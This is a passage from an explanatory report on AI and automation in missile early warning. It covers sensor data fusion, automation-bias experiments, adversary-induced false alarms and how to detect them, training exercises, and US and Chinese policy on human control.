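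AI can weaken the independence of sensor checks by combining the sensors' data too early. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) examines Chinese technical writing on nuclear warning. China has both satellites and radars, but its researchers favor models that merge their data into one verdict. Merging reduces noise and keeps the system working if one sensor fails. But a high merged score could mean that both sensors detected a missile, or that one gave a very strong signal and the other nothing, and the operator may be unable to tell which. Richter and Tom think China probably lacks a firm two-source rule, though they acknowledge that secrecy makes this hard to judge. They mention a design that would preserve the check by using a separate algorithm to assess the data from each kind of sensor.

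### What a person adds

A human reviewer helps most when they know something the sensors don't measure. In 1979, officers knew that relations with Moscow were calm, and in 1983, Petrov had an idea of how a real attack would begin. An officer who sees only the software's output has no such evidence, so requiring their approval adds little besides delay.

People can also reject a system's correct verdict and raise a false alarm themselves. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

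The more common worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then offered an identification, right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The estimated chance of changing it after advice from the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

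Changing an answer can be reasonable, though, because someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. In the practice rounds, participants got an average of 2.65 pictures out of five right, barely better than chance. They also changed their answers most often after advice from a human analyst described as well trained, so some of the effect is deference to any adviser who sounds competent.

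In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. On the easier pictures, members of the public switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 9.0% of trials with AI advice, and cadets in 3.9%. Since only about half of the advice was wrong, the public followed roughly 18% of the wrong advice and cadets 8%. The gap remained after adjustment for skill at the task and knowledge of AI. Training may explain it, but this comparison cannot establish that, because people who choose West Point differ from others in many ways.

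Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in 44% to 45% of trials. That figure is hard to interpret because the advice was correct in only about half the trials, so people would have had to reject nearly all of it. The count must include many participants who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right. The experiment also could not test what people do when a system gives no warning, which is the error that matters most in a surprise attack.

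A person who must approve every alarm is also a target. Suppose an officer can deal with c alarms an hour and a alarms arrive at random. If the time each one takes varies widely around the average, queueing theory gives the average wait in hours before the officer turns to a new alarm as

(a / c) / (c − a)

If each alarm takes two minutes on average, c is 30. With 20 alarms an hour, a new alarm waits four minutes. With 25 it waits ten minutes, and with 29 it waits nearly an hour, if that rate continues long enough. An adversary can therefore cause the officer to reach a true alarm too late without exceeding the officer's capacity.

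Requiring a person's approval makes more sense for the use of force than for every alarm. Software can compare sensors and group alerts about the same object. If the officer does not answer within a set time, readiness measures can begin by default, because the crew can reverse them. Firing by default is much more dangerous, as the second Patriot shootdown showed.

### Measures against induced alarms

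Defenders who want to know whether someone is causing their false alarms first have to record why each one occurred. Strategic Command's instruction requires crews to cancel a false report at once and, when they discover that they have misclassified a missile, to note the cause in the daily report. It also allows crews to switch off the link that distributes reports if a system fault keeps producing false ones. An adversary who could imitate such a fault might therefore persuade the defenders to cut off their own warnings. Nobody appears to have measured whether these rules protect operators' trust.

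Records also help engineers remove the causes of false alarms. Before June 1980, NORAD could not see what it was sending to the other command posts. Its routine test message also had the same format as a real attack warning, so one bad chip could produce a false warning. Engineers then added a display of outgoing messages and gave the test message a different format.

Monitoring the false alarm rate can reveal interference before anyone knows its cause. In the worked example, the system raises about 109 alarms per 10,000 events, and chance alone would very rarely take the count above 141. Adding the 43 induced alarms that made it rational to ignore the system would push the count past 141 about four times in five. An adversary who added only 15 would usually stay below that limit, but over twelve periods of 10,000 events the total would be 180 above normal, or about five standard deviations.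 Defenders should therefore track the running total as well as the latest count. These figures assume that alarms are independent, but real alarms cluster in bad weather, so the limits would have to be wider. Factories have long used control charts, which work this way, to detect faults, but there seems to be no published test of them against someone who induces alarms on purpose.

In a 2003 laboratory study, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make mistakes came to distrust it. Telling them why it might err increased their trust and their reliance on it, even when the detector did not deserve it. An explanation for a false alarm should therefore include what has changed since. For example, learning that a loose cable caused the alarm gives operators no reason to believe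 the next one unless they also learn that the cable has been replaced.

Exercises can change what operators expect to find. If trainers add 20 simulated attacks to the worked example and the system catches 19, the share of alarms that warrant a response rises from 8.7% to 22%. With 100 induced alarms as well, the share is still 12.5%, twice the cutoff. This works only if the crew treats missing a simulated attack as a serious failure, because otherwise the simulated attacks just add more false alarms.

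There is good evidence that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed about 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half did. In 2007 they showed that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare ones afterwards. Airports do something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-rays of luggage. None of this work involved an adversary or a military watch.

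A simulated attack can be mistaken for a real one, as the 1979 tape showed. NORAD afterwards built a separate site for testing software, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a summary by the GAO, the US government's auditor. People may also suspect that a real event is an exercise. When air traffic controllers reported a hijacking on 11 September 2001, staff at NORAD's north-eastern sector asked whether it was real or an exercise. American crews must begin a simulated missile report by saying "exercise" three times, which prevents such mistakes but also tells everyone that no real response is needed. A compromise is to hide the label from the operator who judges the alarm, show it to the supervisor, and end the simulation before anyone can fire.

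### Current rules on human decision

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department last revised in January 2023. Kahn and colleagues still cited it as national policy in May 2026. The directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or mass attacks. In these systems, an air-defence warning leads to force within seconds.

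By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on military AI. Under the declaration, states should train personnel to understand the limits of their systems and to reduce automation bias. The training provision does not mention the opposite error, although operators who have stopped believing true alarms also need training.

The United States and China have made broader statements. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went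 further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

Even a written promise of human involvement would leave most of the problem unsolved, because a person can take part in a decision to fire without knowing it. The Patriot director did so when he ordered his launchers to "ready".

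### Acting on ambiguous warning

Most rules and stages assume that better evidence will arrive in time. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that military planners should stop relying on that assumption. In a podcast of the same name, Copple (2025) defined ambiguous warning as knowing that something is coming but not quite what or when. Unambiguous warning means knowing what will happen, when and how. Copple once watched American officers try for more than 90 minutes to agree on what would count as unambiguous, and they disagreed more at the end than at the start.

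Israel's plans before October 1973 assumed 48 hours of unambiguous warning, but Egypt's yearly exercises made its preparations for war look routine until it was too late. At Pearl Harbor in December 1941, radar operators reported a large group of aircraft about an hour before the attack. The duty officer took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. Officers at Darwin supposedly made a similar mistake ten weeks later, when they took the attacking aircraft for American P-40s. The argument against waiting for certainty is strongest when the adversary practises deception, because such an adversary can nearly always create some doubt and so decide when the defenders may mobilise.

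Copple says little about the drawbacks of acting earlier. Most of the cases ended in an attack, and they leave out ambiguous warnings that no attack followed. If one ambiguous warning in twenty precedes an attack, mobilising every time is worthwhile only if a surprise attack is more than 19 times as bad as a needless mobilisation. If Israel had answered each of Egypt's twenty or so call-ups of reservists in 1973 with a mobilisation as expensive as the one that spring, it would have spent about 200 million dollars. An adversary that knew of such a policy could have exhausted Israel without fighting.

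Mobilising can also cause the war it is meant to prepare for, because it gives the other side an ambiguous warning of attack. Barrett cites NATO's 1983 exercise Able Archer, which Soviet leaders temporarily mistook for cover for a nuclear strike, though historians dispute how seriously they believed this. If both sides followed Copple's advice, one side's precautions could trigger the other's.

These drawbacks are much smaller for steps that are easy to reverse and hard to mistake for an attack, such as moving aircraft into shelters or putting extra crews on the radars. But such steps may not be enough. In 1973, Israel's regular army was already on alert but still needed the reserves.
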